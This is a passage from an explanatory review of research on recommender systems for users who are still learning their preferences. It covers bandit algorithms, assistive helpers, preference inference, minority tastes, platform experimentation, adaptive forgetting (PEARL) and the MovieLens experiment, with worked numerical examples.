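Here nᵢ is the number of items of that kind she has accepted, n is the total number she has accepted, and α measures how willing she is to explore. She refuses a recommendation only if some other kind is clearly better, meaning that the bottom of its interval is at or above the top of the recommended kind's interval. The system sees whether she accepts an item, but not how much she enjoys it.

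Suppose α is 1, her pop tracks have averaged 5, and her jazz tracks have averaged 6. After ten tracks of each, the margin is 0.77. Pop might be worth as much as 5.77 to her and jazz as little as 5.23, so she still accepts pop. After 50 tracks of each, the margin is 0.43. Pop's interval now ends at 5.43 and jazz's starts at 5.57, so she refuses pop.

An acceptance is weak evidence of what this user enjoys most. She accepted dozens of pop tracks while enjoying jazz more, so an observer who applied revealed preference to those choices would have wrongly concluded that she preferred pop. A refusal is much better evidence, but only once she has some experience, because the chance that one of her intervals misses the true average is at most 2/nᵅ, and this bound is too loose to be useful after only a few tracks.

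Yao and colleagues' algorithm therefore has two phases. In the sweeping phase, it recommends one kind of item until she refuses it, then moves on to another. When she has refused every kind once, it starts again with all of them. This gives her experience while keeping refusals rare. In the elimination phase, it always recommends the kind she has accepted least often and permanently drops any kind she refuses, until only one is left as its answer.

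#### Why the error falls so slowly

If the app could see her enjoyment, it could do the averaging itself. Each further observation would cut the chance of choosing the wrong kind by a roughly constant factor, so the app would need a number of observations proportional to ln(1/δ) to get that chance down to δ.

When she hides her enjoyment, the app has to rely on her conclusions. Asking again doesn't make them more reliable, because she learns nothing from a track she refuses and would give the same answer. They improve only if she accepts more tracks. With α equal to 1, the chance that her intervals lead to a wrong conclusion shrinks like 1/n, so the app needs a number of interactions proportional to 1/δ to reach an error probability of δ. Ignoring constants, an error probability of 0.01 takes 100 interactions, compared with about 4.6 if the number grew as ln(1/δ). For 0.001, it takes 1,000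 compared with 6.9.

Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement in the worst case. They construct two situations with different best items in which the user may well give exactly the same responses unless she accepts on the order of (1/δ)^(1/α) recommendations. At an error probability δ of 0.01, that is about 10 for a more exploratory user with α = 2 and about 316 for a less exploratory one with α = 0.8. However, a more exploratory user also takes longer to refuse anything in the elimination phase.

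The elimination phase takes only about ln(1/δ) steps. Once the user has enough experience, her choices are nearly as informative as observing her enjoyment directly would be, so almost all of the extra steps are spent waiting for her to learn.

#### Simulated users

Yao and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated problems for each setting. With 100 kinds of item and a target error of 1%, it found the best kind every time, after about 20,000 recommendations. An app that made the same number of recommendations, but offered every kind equally often and then picked the one accepted most, was right only 13% of the time. A leading method that assumes independent feedback from unchanging tastes took about 27,500 recommendations and was right 93% of the time. With 10% of the responses made random, a version of the algorithm that waited for several refusals before dropping a kind still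 met its accuracy targets.

These users followed the assumed rule, apart from the random responses, so the results don't show how well the algorithm would work with people. The algorithm is also slow. With 20 genres, it needed about 4,000 recommendations, which would take 200 days at 20 tracks a day, and the listener's tastes would have to stay fixed throughout. But much of that time is spent guarding against the worst case. For less exploratory users and 20 kinds of item, the full procedure took nearly 30,000 recommendations. Cutting the sweeping phase to 20 acceptances reduced the total to about 1,600, and the algorithm was still right 98.7% of the time.

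The number of kinds matters, so a platform would have to use broad ones. In *Personalizing Recommendations for a Learning User*, Wang and Putrevu describe how the algorithm might work for the grocery company Instacart, where one kind could be a whole category such as dairy products. They report on a talk Instacart hosted, not a trial with its customers.

### Comparing two items at a time

An explorative user learns about each kind of item separately, so trying jazz tells her nothing about blues. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) drop this restriction in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*. They describe each item by d features, and the user's enjoyment depends on how much weight she gives each feature. She doesn't know these weights but estimates them from everything she has consumed, so she predicts her enjoyment more accurately for items similar to those she has tried.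 In each round, the system shows her two items and observes which one she picks.

Regret here is the total enjoyment she loses because the system doesn't always show her best item. (It has nothing to do with whether she feels sorry afterwards.) Over T rounds it is

R_T = Σ [2u(best item) − u(first item shown) − u(second item shown)]

If her best item is worth 10 and the system shows her items worth 8 and 7, that round adds 5 to the regret.

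The system keeps track of the region of weights that fit the user's choices so far. If she knew her own tastes, it could pick each pair so that her answer ruled out about half of the region. Since she is still learning, her answer about unfamiliar items may be wrong, so the system allows a margin of error and rules out less than half. If the margin needed is too wide, it leaves the region unchanged and shows her items she knows less well, so that she can answer better later.

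Yao and colleagues prove that the regret of this algorithm is at most of order

d² T^(1/2 + γ)

where γ measures how slowly or erratically she learns, from 0 for a very good learner up to just below ½. If γ is 0, four times as many rounds halve the bound on average regret per round. If γ is ¼, halving it takes sixteen times as many. At ½, her estimates may never settle on her true tastes, and the system may go on losing just as much in every round. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order √T, which nearly matches their bound for very good learners. For slower learners, they don't know whether a better algorithm exists.

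This result is encouraging because the user can be optimistic, pessimistic or inconsistent about unfamiliar items, as long as the effect fades with experience. But the bound also requires a very large and varied set of items, and the experiments used synthetic data.

### A helper that sees requests but not enjoyment

Chan and colleagues give the system more control. In their assistive multi-armed bandit, a person asks for one of several options in each round, and a helper sees the request and decides which option she gets. For example, a listener might ask for jazz and get folk. She experiences the result and learns from it, but the helper never finds out how good it was.

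If she knows her own tastes and only slips occasionally, helping her is easy. The helper can give her whatever she has requested most often. Suppose she asks for the better of two genres 60% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time. The total expected loss is then at most

(difference in value) / (√0.6 − √0.4)²

or about 50 times the difference between one track of each, however long she listens.

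The same strategy can fail with a learner. The listener with the unlucky first track asks for her old genre from then on, and the helper keeps playing it. Neither discovers the mistake, so the regret grows without limit. Chan and colleagues prove that a helper can avoid this if the listener most often requests whatever has done best so far. The helper still follows her most frequent request, but it never stops trying every option, though it does so less and less often.

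#### Bad learners who are easy to read

A person who learns badly on her own can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose each track is either good or bad to her, and she follows win-stay lose-shift, requesting the same genre after a good track and a different one after a bad track. She does poorly alone because a single bad track drives her away from her favourite genre. But her next request always reveals whether she liked the last track, so a helper can do as well as if it had seen all her reactions. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, her regret with a trained helper was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

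The explorative user is at the other extreme, since she may accept fifty pop tracks in a row whether or not she enjoyed each one. What the system can infer depends less on how well she learns than on how much her choices reveal about her experiences. Chan and colleagues make this precise. Suppose there are N options, equally likely to be the best, and the helper picks a wrong one at most a fraction f of the time. Then her choices must carry at least

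(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits

of information about which option is best. With 16 genres and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In their simulations, the more information people's first five choices carried, the lower their regret with a helper (a correlation of −0.82).

#### When the helper has the wrong model

All of this assumes that the helper knows how the person learns. Chan and colleagues also trained helpers for one kind of learner and tested them on other kinds. The table shows the change in the number of good results over 50 rounds, compared with no help.

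| How the person chooses | Helper assumes the right rule | Helper assumes she knows her tastes | Helper assumes the worst wrong learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | −2.20 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 |
| Picks each option with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 |
| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | −1.19 |
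| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

A helper that assumed people already knew their tastes usually left them worse off than having no helper. But a helper with the wrong model of how people learn could do as much harm, so it isn't enough for a platform to recognise that its users are learning. The near-optimal learner did worse with a helper, even one built for her, because the helper's training was only approximate and she had little to gain from help.

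More hopefully, the helper trained for people who usually pick the option that has worked best so far also improved results for the next three kinds of learner in the table. A model that is wrong about most people may therefore still be useful. Chan and colleagues caution that they used simple rules in place of real human behaviour, which nobody knows how to describe exactly.

### What a passive observer can learn

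A researcher working from an old log can't offer users anything or change their requests. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses two models of the learner to study what such an observer can infer.

In the no-regret model, the learner can choose in any way, as long as her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. Her regret is the total value she would have got by always choosing the best option, minus the total value of what she chose. Suppose jazz is worth 1 to her and pop is worth 0. If she plays pop 10 times in her first 100 choices and 30 times in her first 10,000, her average regret falls from 0.1 to 0.003.

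The observer can identify her favourite option by guessing in each round that it is the one she chose in the previous round. These guesses repeat her mistakes one round late, so if values lie between 0 and 1, they lose at most 1 more in total than her own choices did.

But the observer may learn nothing else. Suppose a listener plays jazz every time. She may love jazz and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. In both cases she has no regret and her log is the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much a no-regret learner values each option, however long the log. An app could safely play her more jazz, but it would have no basis for choosing another genre if jazz became unavailable.

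The guarantee also doesn't cover the listener who wrongly dropped a genre. It assumes that average regret falls to zero, but hers never does, because she loses 2 points on every song. A system that guessed her favourite from her last choice would get it wrong forever.

#### Learning from noisy choices

The other model adds noise to the learner's choices. She picks option a with probability proportional to exp(β × her current estimate of a), and her estimates approach the true values over time. This is the logit again, with estimates in place of utilities, and β measures how reliably she picks the option she thinks best. Because she sometimes picks her second or third favourite, her choices also reveal something about how she values the options below her favourite.

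The observer can estimate a user's preferences by counting how often she has chosen each option and taking logarithms. Suppose β is 1, and a listener has played jazz 60% of the time, pop 30% and folk 10%. The estimated gap between jazz and pop is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, and the gap between pop and folk is ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. The plays she made early on, when she knew little, bias these estimates, but the bias fades as she makes more choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the total error in her own estimates over T choices grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

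The bound is much weaker for options she seldom picks. It is inversely proportional to the share of the rarest option, so it is ten times larger if she plays folk 1% of the time than if she plays it 10%. The observer must also know β. If β were 2, the observer would infer gaps half as large from the same log.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy learner is unrealistic, because she must eventually learn the exact value of every option. They also leave open whether the results hold when the same option gives varying rewards, as a genre does when a listener enjoys some of its tracks more than others.

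### Measurement error and minority tastes

A system that serves many people can partly make up for noisy evidence about one user by relying on what most people like. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, shows how this affects people with unusual tastes. In his model, a minority of users likes one kind of content and the majority likes another. The system gets a noisy signal of each user's taste and recommends the kind that user is more likely to enjoy.

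Suppose 20% of listeners prefer jazz and the rest prefer pop. The signal follows a bell curve centred on 0 for jazz fans and 1 for pop fans, with standard deviation κ. If m is the minority's share, the system recommends jazz to anyone whose signal is below

½ + κ² ln(m/(1 − m))

With no noise, the cut-off is halfway between the groups. As noise increases, the cut-off moves away from the pop fans, because the system relies more on the fact that most people like pop.

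| Noise κ | Jazz fans who get jazz | Pop fans who get jazz | Jazz as a share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 5% | 16% |
| 1 | 19% | 3% | 6% |

The system is doing its best for listeners as a whole, and most of the mistakes still fall on jazz fans.

Other kinds of error can favour the minority. Suppose the signal correctly identifies every jazz fan but also mistakes a quarter of pop fans for jazz fans. Only half the listeners with a jazz signal then prefer jazz, so the system does equally well by recommending either genre to that group. If it breaks such ties in favour of jazz, it recommends jazz to 40% of listeners, twice the share who prefer it. Haupt proves that a minority's content can never get a larger share of recommendations than twice the minority's share of listeners. It gets none when the signal is pure noise.

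Haupt also states a theorem that if errors are symmetric between the two groups, the minority's content can never get a larger share of recommendations than the minority's share of users. This holds for the bell curves above, but it is not true in general. Suppose 20% of listeners are jazz fans and the system mistakes 10% of each group for the other. It then identifies 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of listeners as jazz fans. Since 69% of those listeners really are jazz fans, the system should recommend jazz to all of them, which gives jazz 26% of recommendations instead of 20%.

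Haupt takes the errors as given, but the way users learn suggests which errors may be more common. A jazz fan who gives up on jazz after an unlucky first track looks like a pop fan permanently. A pop fan who tries jazz and dislikes it soon goes back to pop, so she looks like a jazz fan only briefly. If most people start with the popular genre, these errors would mostly hide minority tastes. The system would then recommend less jazz, giving these jazz fans fewer chances to find out what they like.

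### Which assumptions about the learner are testable

A platform can test some of these assumptions with choices alone. The explorative user's interval for a kind of item she has never tried is unlimited, so she should never refuse it. A user who turns down opera without having heard any violates this assumption. Many people probably refuse things they have never tried, since players in the game with imaginary fruits left many of the fruits untried. The 2022 model by Yao and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing for beliefs that users formed before they arrived.

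A variant of the "surprise me" experiment would test whether users already know their tastes. The platform could randomly give each new listener a first jazz track that most people enjoy or one that few do, then offer everyone the same jazz tracks. If listeners' tastes are fixed and they already know them, the first track should not affect how many they accept later.

The platform would need ratings as well as requests to identify which learning rule a listener follows. Suppose it assumes that she follows win-stay lose-shift, so when she asks for the same genre again, it infers that she enjoyed the last track. No sequence of requests can contradict the assumption, because the platform works out her enjoyment from the requests. Ratings after each track could contradict it, for example if she often stayed with a genre after rating a track badly.

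Laboratory experiments differ on how people choose while they are learning. Yao and colleagues cite a 2013 bandit experiment by Shunan Zhang and Angela Yu, in which people tracked their confidence about each option and eliminated the worse ones. Simpler rules, such as win-stay lose-shift, better described the choices of most of Hudja and Woods's subjects. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a helper that assumes the wrong strategy could be worse than no helper.

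The no-regret assumption is harder to test. It describes long-run behavior, so no finite log can refute it. Even over a finite period, estimating regret requires knowing how much the person would have enjoyed options she never tried. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the values themselves, as in the fruit game, but people may explore real music differently from imaginary fruit.

To test the logit model of noisy learners, the platform could add a duplicate jazz playlist once their choices have settled. If pop keeps its share, the logit is wrong, and so are the gaps in taste calculated from it. Even if the logit is right, choices alone can't reveal β, because doubling β and halving every gap in value leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

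To find out whether its errors hide minority tastes, a platform would need to measure the tastes of a sample of listeners without relying on their clicks. It could ask them to rate a varied set of tracks over several weeks, long enough for them to learn what they like, and then check how often its ordinary recommender had misclassified jazz fans as pop fans and the reverse.

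## What to recommend to a user who is still learning

An app that models how a listener learns still needs a rule for choosing what to play her next. Most recommenders play whatever the listener is most likely to accept, which works well if she knows her tastes. But a listener who is still learning is most likely to accept what she already knows, so this rule can keep her from finding out about other music.

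A second track can be worth recommending to the listener who dropped a new genre after one bad track. Suppose, as before, that her true average for the new genre is either 2 or 6, and that her old genre is worth 4. The odds are ten to one that she dislikes the new genre, in which case another track gives her 2 points less than the old genre would. If she is the one in eleven who would enjoy it, the track gives her 2 points more on average, and there is about a 70% chance that it raises her belief enough to bring her back. The extra track loses her (10/11) × 2 − (1/11) × 2 = 1.6 points on average, and adds (1/11) × 0.7 × 2 = 0.13 points to each song she plays afterwards. Ignoring the few people who return to a genre they dislike, the gain makes up for the loss if she has at least 13 songs still to play, less than a day's listening for many people. But an app that ranks by the chance of acceptance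 would never play the track, because she would refuse it.

### Shoppers who misjudge what matters to them

Trying one thing can also teach a person about many others. *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights* (Dzyabura and Hauser, 2019) models shoppers who are still learning how much each attribute of a product matters to them. In its example, someone who test-drives cars might find that she undervalued trunk space and overvalued sunroofs. She then revises her estimate of every car with either feature, including cars she hasn't driven.

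Suppose a shopper values every car in a showroom at 10, not counting any sunroof or big trunk. She thinks a sunroof adds 4 and a big trunk adds 2, but for her they actually add 1 and 5. One car has only the sunroof and another has only the big trunk. A test drive subtracts 1.5 for her time and trouble, and shows her how much she values the features of the car she drives. She won't buy a car with a feature she hasn't tried.

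A system that recommends the car she is most likely to buy picks the one with the sunroof, which she expects to be worth 14. She drives it and finds that it is worth 11. She still expects the car with the big trunk to be worth only 12, and a gain of 1 doesn't justify another drive, so she buys the sunroof and ends up with 9.5 after subtracting 1.5 for the drive. If the system had recommended the big trunk first, she would have found that it was worth 15, bought it, and ended up with 13.5. The sunroof recommendation would still look like a success in the sales records, because she bought the car the system predicted she would buy.

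The system may be wrong about her. If she had judged both features correctly, she would drive the car with the big trunk, find that it was worth 12, then drive the car with the sunroof and buy it. After two drives she would have 14 − 3 = 11, instead of the 12.5 she would have had by starting with the sunroof. Recommending the big trunk therefore gains her 4 if she is mistaken and loses her 1.5 if she isn't. It is the better recommendation if the chance that she is mistaken is above 1.5/5.5, or about 27%, so it can be better even when she probably knows her own tastes.

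Suppose there is also an expensive car with both features, whose price takes 6 off its value to her. It is worth 10 whether or not her estimates are right, so she would never buy it. But she can learn the value of both features from one drive in it, and then buy the right car without driving that one first.

| First car she drives | Outcome if she misjudged the features | Outcome if she judged them correctly |
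|---|---|---|
| Sunroof | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Big trunk | 13.5 | 11 |
| Both features, too expensive to buy | 13.5 | 12.5 |

In this example, the best recommendation is the car she is certain not to buy. In standard search models, the best recommendation is the product with the highest option value, which is what a shopper can expect to gain by inspecting it when she can fall back on something else. Dzyabura and Hauser show that this product may also be the wrong one to recommend when she is learning what matters to her, because inspecting one product changes what she expects from all the others. They find that recommendations improve if the system encourages her to try products with varied attributes, products she undervalues, or products on which its starting estimates differ from hers.

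In simulations with synthetic data, Dzyabura and Hauser's proposed systems beat the benchmark ones, especially when the shoppers were novices and the system had good starting estimates. This may be because, as in the showroom, experienced shoppers are less likely to be mistaken about their tastes, and a system with poor estimates sends people who know their tastes on wasted test drives. Dzyabura and Hauser also report empirical evidence that consumers learn their preference weights while they search, that a system can predict the changes, and that one of their proposed systems encourages learning. These results don't establish whether people end up happier with what they buy.

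### Small steps towards an unfamiliar genre

A shopper on a test drive has agreed to give the car a fair trial, but a listener can skip an unfamiliar song after a few seconds. Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, tested whether people take to a new genre more readily if a system leads them there from music they already like. They used data from a music video platform to measure how similar songs are, combining expert labels and playlists, users' likes and plays, and the sound itself. Their system then builds paths between genres:

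1. It links each song to its ten nearest neighbours.
2. It picks central songs from the music the listener likes and from the genre she wants to explore, spaced apart so that they represent different subgenres.
3. It finds the shortest chain of links from each starting song to each target song, and adds or removes songs until every path has the same length.
4. At each step of the journey, it chooses 20 paths and plays the current song from each.

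The system starts with no information about which paths will suit her, so it sets the chance that she likes a song on any path at 1/2. A like raises the estimate for that path to 2/3, and a dislike lowers it to 1/3. The system also adjusts the estimates for other paths according to how similar their songs are. If she likes a song, the estimate for a path whose song has a similarity of 0.6 to it rises from 1/2 to 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. To choose the 20 paths, the system draws a random value for each path from its current probability distribution and takes the highest. The draws vary more for paths with little data, so the system sometimes picks one of those over a path with a better average. This approach, called Thompson sampling, is a common way to handle a bandit problem.

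In the evaluation, 21 people each named 20 songs they enjoyed and a genre they wanted to get to know, then worked through six sets of 20 recommendations. Six people heard the new genre from the start, eight followed the paths at random, and seven followed paths that adapted to their feedback.

| Group | Songs liked, out of 120 | Share of target-genre songs liked | Final affinity for the genre, out of 7 |
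|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the new genre | 14.3 | 12% | 1.9 |
| Small steps without feedback | 42.3 | 28% | 4.6 |
| Small steps with feedback | 47.7 | 40% | 5.2 |

People who took small steps did significantly better on all three measures than those who went straight to the new genre. Their total likes are weak evidence, because their early songs were close to music they had said they enjoyed. The share of target-genre songs they liked is better evidence, but their paths may have led to the songs in that genre that most resembled their old favourites. The groups would have been easier to compare if everyone had rated the same few songs from their chosen genre before and after.

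Nonnemaker and colleagues summarise their results as significant improvements over both alternatives, but the extra likes from using feedback were not statistically significant. The groups were very small, some participants worked for the platform, and 9 of the 30 people who began the study didn't finish. Everyone had also asked to explore a genre, so the results may not apply to a listener who only wants music while she cooks.

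Still, there is a good theoretical reason to start a learner with small steps. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of a new genre would average 6 overall, but 7 for the tracks closest to her existing tastes. The chance that she drops the genre after the first track is 6.7% if that track is an ordinary one, as before, but 2.3% if it is one of the closest. Because the closest tracks aren't typical, after three of them she would expect about 6.5 from the genre. She would be slightly disappointed later, but she would hear enough of the genre to correct her belief.

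### Experimenting on early shoppers

A listener who puts up with an odd song may get better recommendations afterwards. On other platforms, one person does the exploring and somebody else gets the benefit. Janssen and Mauring (2025), in *Dual Learning*, model a platform whose shoppers each visit once. A shopper's utility for a product is

(1 − δ) × common value + δ × personal match

A product's common value is the same for everyone, and δ measures how much personal taste matters. A user pays a cost to inspect a product and immediately sees its utility to her, so she has nothing to learn about her tastes. The platform observes which products she inspects and buys, but not how much she likes them. It announces how it will rank products and aims to find, in the long run, those with a high common value.

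Suppose that everyone has the same tastes (δ = 0), that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an inspection costs 0.08. A shopper with a random list should buy the first product she finds that is worth at least 0.6. If she has found one worth exactly 0.6, the expected gain from another inspection is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, which equals the cost. If the platform puts the first shopper's purchase at the top of every later list, everyone else buys it too, because the rest of the list is still random and they have no reason to look further. The product may be worth little more than 0.6.

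The platform can learn more by holding this information back. It first gives a group of shoppers random lists, and they buy a variety of products worth at least 0.6. It then shows only those products to a second group. These shoppers know that every product on their lists is worth at least 0.6, so they hold out for 0.75. A third group, shown only what the second group bought, holds out for 0.80. The threshold keeps rising with each new group but never passes 0.84. Products above that level are worth 0.92 on average, so a shopper who has found one worth 0.84 would expect to gain only 0.08 from inspecting another, which is no more than the inspection costs.

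Later shoppers gain from this experimentation, and early ones lose. If the platform never experimented, each shopper after the first would get a product worth 0.8 on average, or 0.72 after subtracting the cost of one inspection. Shoppers who see random lists get 0.6 after subtracting their inspection costs, so they lose 0.12, and they never come back to share in the later gain. The next group gets 0.75, and the last shoppers get 0.84. Some sellers also lose, because a good product that nobody happened to inspect early on disappears from the lists.

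Janssen and Mauring find that the platform learns more when personal taste matters more. A shopper whose personal match with the top product is poor will look further, and the platform then learns something about the alternatives from her purchase. If personal taste matters enough, the platform can find a product whose common value is arbitrarily close to the highest possible. That product has the broadest appeal, but a shopper with unusual tastes may still have to search for what she wants.

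Competition can prevent these experiments, because shoppers would rather use a platform that isn't experimenting on them. If shoppers don't know how many customers each platform has had, competing platforms don't experiment, so they learn less than a monopoly would. If shoppers do know, they expect the largest platform to have the best recommendations and will tolerate a little more experimenting there. That platform can then learn as much as a monopoly in the long run, and even a rival whose site is easier to search may fail to draw customers away from it.

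The process also depends on shoppers knowing how the platform ranks products. If they all believed their lists were random, they would never hold out for more than 0.6, and the platform would learn little.

### Forgetting old data

A product's common value never changes in this model, so old purchases remain good evidence. But a listener's tastes may change, and then her old plays can mislead an app. The simplest remedy is to use only recent data, or to give older data less weight. This also discards information that is still correct, though, since a listener who has stopped liking pop may dislike long tracks as much as before.

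Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, proposed a system that looks for users whose tastes have changed. It groups people who respond alike and recommends items that others in the same group liked. Occasionally it shows everyone random test items and groups them again. If a user has moved to a different group, the system stops making its usual recommendations to her until it next restarts for everyone, and it keeps her new ratings from distorting the recommendations for her old group. However, all users have to see random items so that the system can find the few who have changed.

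Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, avoid special test items by using the prediction errors that a system makes anyway. For each user, their method, also called PEARL, keeps a running average ε of the gap between its predictions and her ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each rating,

new ε = 0.3 × old ε + 0.7 × latest error

Suppose the predictions for a user are usually off by 0.1. If her ratings suddenly change and the next prediction is off by 0.6, ε jumps to 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45. To choose what to show her, the system gives each item a score of

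predicted rating + γ × ε × uncertainty about the item

where γ is a constant. When ε is near zero, the system shows her whatever it expects her to like best. When ε is large, it favours items it is unsure about.

In most systems of this kind, uncertainty only shrinks as data accumulate. PEARL increases it again when a prediction error is larger than the user's running average, but only for the combination of features on which the prediction failed. For example, if a chatbot user who wanted short answers now wants long ones but still prefers a formal style, PEARL increases the uncertainty about length and not about style. Discounting all old data would increase both.

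The researchers tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. They selected about 5,000 cases in which a person had rated four answers quite differently. After training the system, they reversed the ratings of half the users, so that each person's favourite answer became her least favourite. The system then chose one of the four answers at a time and received only that answer's rating.

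| Method | Average reward with half the users flipped |
|---|---|
| Best answer every time | 0.875 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Discounting all old data mildly | 0.614 |
| Always showing the predicted favourite, with updates | 0.601 |
| Discounting all old data strongly | 0.581 |
| Using only recent data (best version) | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Never updating | 0.541 |

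When nobody's ratings flipped, PEARL scored 0.681 and always showing the predicted favourite scored 0.684, so exploring lowered the score only slightly. When the ratings of half the users flipped, PEARL led that simpler method by 4 points on a scale of 100, although the lead is 2.8 points in another table in the paper.

These results came after ten passes through the same data, which averaged only three or four interactions per user. Few real users would rate the same answers ten times while a system adapted to them. On the first pass, PEARL led by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. When only a quarter of the users had flipped, showing the predicted favourite beat PEARL by 1.3 points on the first pass.

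Complete reversals of taste are also rare. In a test with milder changes, the ratings of three quarters of the users shifted over three passes and then stopped changing. PEARL scored 3.6 points higher than showing the predicted favourite, but only 0.2 points higher than the version without selective forgetting, so nearly all the benefit in this test came from exploring more with users who had become hard to predict.

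### What prediction errors miss

An error shows that a user has become hard to predict, but not why. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy say that preferences change quickly when, for example, a user discovers a new domain. But someone who discovers jazz may already have had a taste for it without knowing. If an app predicts a 10% chance that she will accept a jazz track and she accepts it, the error is 0.9 whether she has just discovered a taste she already had or has only recently developed one.

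Ratings of several tracks could distinguish a user who is still learning their tastes from one whose tastes are changing, because a learner's ratings stay level. Clicks shift in either case. The PEARL paper tests its method on ratings and leaves its extension to implicit feedback, such as clicks, for future work.

Whether she is still learning or her taste has changed, the app should stop relying on her old refusals of jazz, so selective forgetting helps. But the app can't determine from its errors about jazz alone which case applies. If she is still learning, it should try her on other unfamiliar music next, and if her taste has changed, it should recheck the genres she knows well.

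A detector based on errors can also miss the listener who most needs to explore. Once she has dropped a genre she would have enjoyed, she refuses it every time, as the app predicts. If the app puts the chance of acceptance at 5%, each refusal counts as an error of only 0.05. The running average of her errors falls towards 0.05, so the app explores less, although she still hasn't found out what she likes. To help her, the app would need another basis for exploring, such as the number of tracks she has heard in each genre.

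### Who bears the cost, and who chooses the direction

Exploration can improve the average result and still make some people worse off. In the PEARL experiment, users whose ratings had flipped missed out on an average reward of 0.227 per choice with exploration, compared with 0.355 when the system always showed the predicted favourite. But users whose ratings had stayed the same missed out on 0.240 with exploration, compared with 0.190 without it. Like the early shoppers, they did worse because of exploration that mainly helped others. Elsewhere, though, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe the two methods' results for these users as similar.

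The main risk for a platform is that people leave before they benefit from exploration. Suppose a listener would play another 1,000 songs on an app, and there is a 1% chance that one unwelcome track makes her cancel. Playing that track reduces her expected listening by ten songs. She may discover a genre she will enjoy for years, but the app makes up for the lost listening only if happier listeners play more music or keep their subscriptions longer. An app that judges its experiments by a week of engagement could therefore reject exploration that would have made its users better off.

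A platform that steers people's discoveries also influences what they listen to, even if it never changes their tastes. Suppose a listener values songs in her usual genre at 4 points each. She would value jazz songs at 6 and folk songs at 7 if she tried them, but she expects less than 4 from either. The app introduces her to jazz. She gains 2 points a song, gives jazz high ratings, and has no reason to try folk. If the app chose jazz because its licence fees were lower, nobody could tell from her clicks or ratings.

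A car shopper in a showroom has a similar problem. A recommendation helps her most when she would have chosen differently, so she can't tell beforehand whether the system is correcting her mistake or clearing old stock. She can use a test drive to rule out a car she dislikes, but she may still buy a decent car that suits her less well than one the system left out.

Every ranking has some influence, as a defender of steering can fairly point out, and an app that ranks by expected clicks leaves the listener with a genre worth 4, which is worse for her than jazz. But that doesn't mean the app should choose the genre for her. In the study by Nonnemaker and colleagues, listeners picked the genre and the system picked only the route to it. That works for a listener who is already curious about folk. For one who isn't, the app could choose at random among the genres it predicts would suit her about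 equally well, which would at least stop it from favouring the cheapest.

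## Whether recommendations inform users or change their tastes

A listener whose app introduced her to folk may have liked folk all along without knowing it, or she may like it now because the app kept playing it. She plays more folk in both cases, so play counts alone don't show whether the app informed her or changed her tastes. Most experiments on real platforms count plays, clicks or purchases. A few have also asked people how much they expected to like something before they tried it, or how much they enjoyed it afterwards.

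### The MovieLens experiment

MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website where people get film recommendations and rate films they have watched elsewhere. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment on the site from March to October 2021. They invited 4,572 active users and analysed the 1,006 who stayed for at least a week and completed at least one survey.

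For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down this list three films at a time and randomly assigned one of each three to each of these groups:

- Recommended films could appear among the "top picks" on the user's home page, along with their predicted ratings. The survey could also ask about them.
- Exposure-only films could appear in the survey but never among the recommendations.
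- Control films appeared in neither.

The survey covered ten films and appeared when a user returned to the site. If she hadn't seen a film, she predicted her rating and said how sure she was. She saw the title and poster but not the site's prediction, so the survey drew her attention to the film without recommending it.

In the November 2022 draft, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films they were only exposed to, and 3.0% of the recommended films. The three groups of films had almost the same predicted ratings, so the recommended ones weren't simply better. The small effect of exposure alone suggests that recommendations do more than remind people that a film exists. The June 2026 version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced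 consumers. Everyone in the study had already rated more than 100 films, so newcomers might respond more strongly.

Information may not explain all of the 1.6-point gap between recommendation and exposure. A top pick sits in a prominent row, one click from a trailer, while a survey question disappears once the user answers it. But the surveys also give direct evidence about beliefs. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. Recommending a film to users who had been unsure about it made them more certain and moved their expected ratings towards the site's predictions.

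Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. Suppose a user expects a film to be worth 6 to her, the site predicts 8, and the site's errors have a variance of 4. If the errors in her own estimate also have a variance of 4, she gives the prediction a weight of one half and now expects 7. If their variance is only 1, she gives the prediction a weight of one fifth and expects 6.4.

Recommendations also raised the chance that a user visited a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, whereas exposure alone made no difference. Users who visited the page changed their beliefs more, but they may already have been more willing to change their minds.

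Aridor and colleagues could measure a user's expectations only for films she hadn't yet watched. The users most persuaded by a recommendation had often watched the film by the next survey, so the researchers consider their test conservative.

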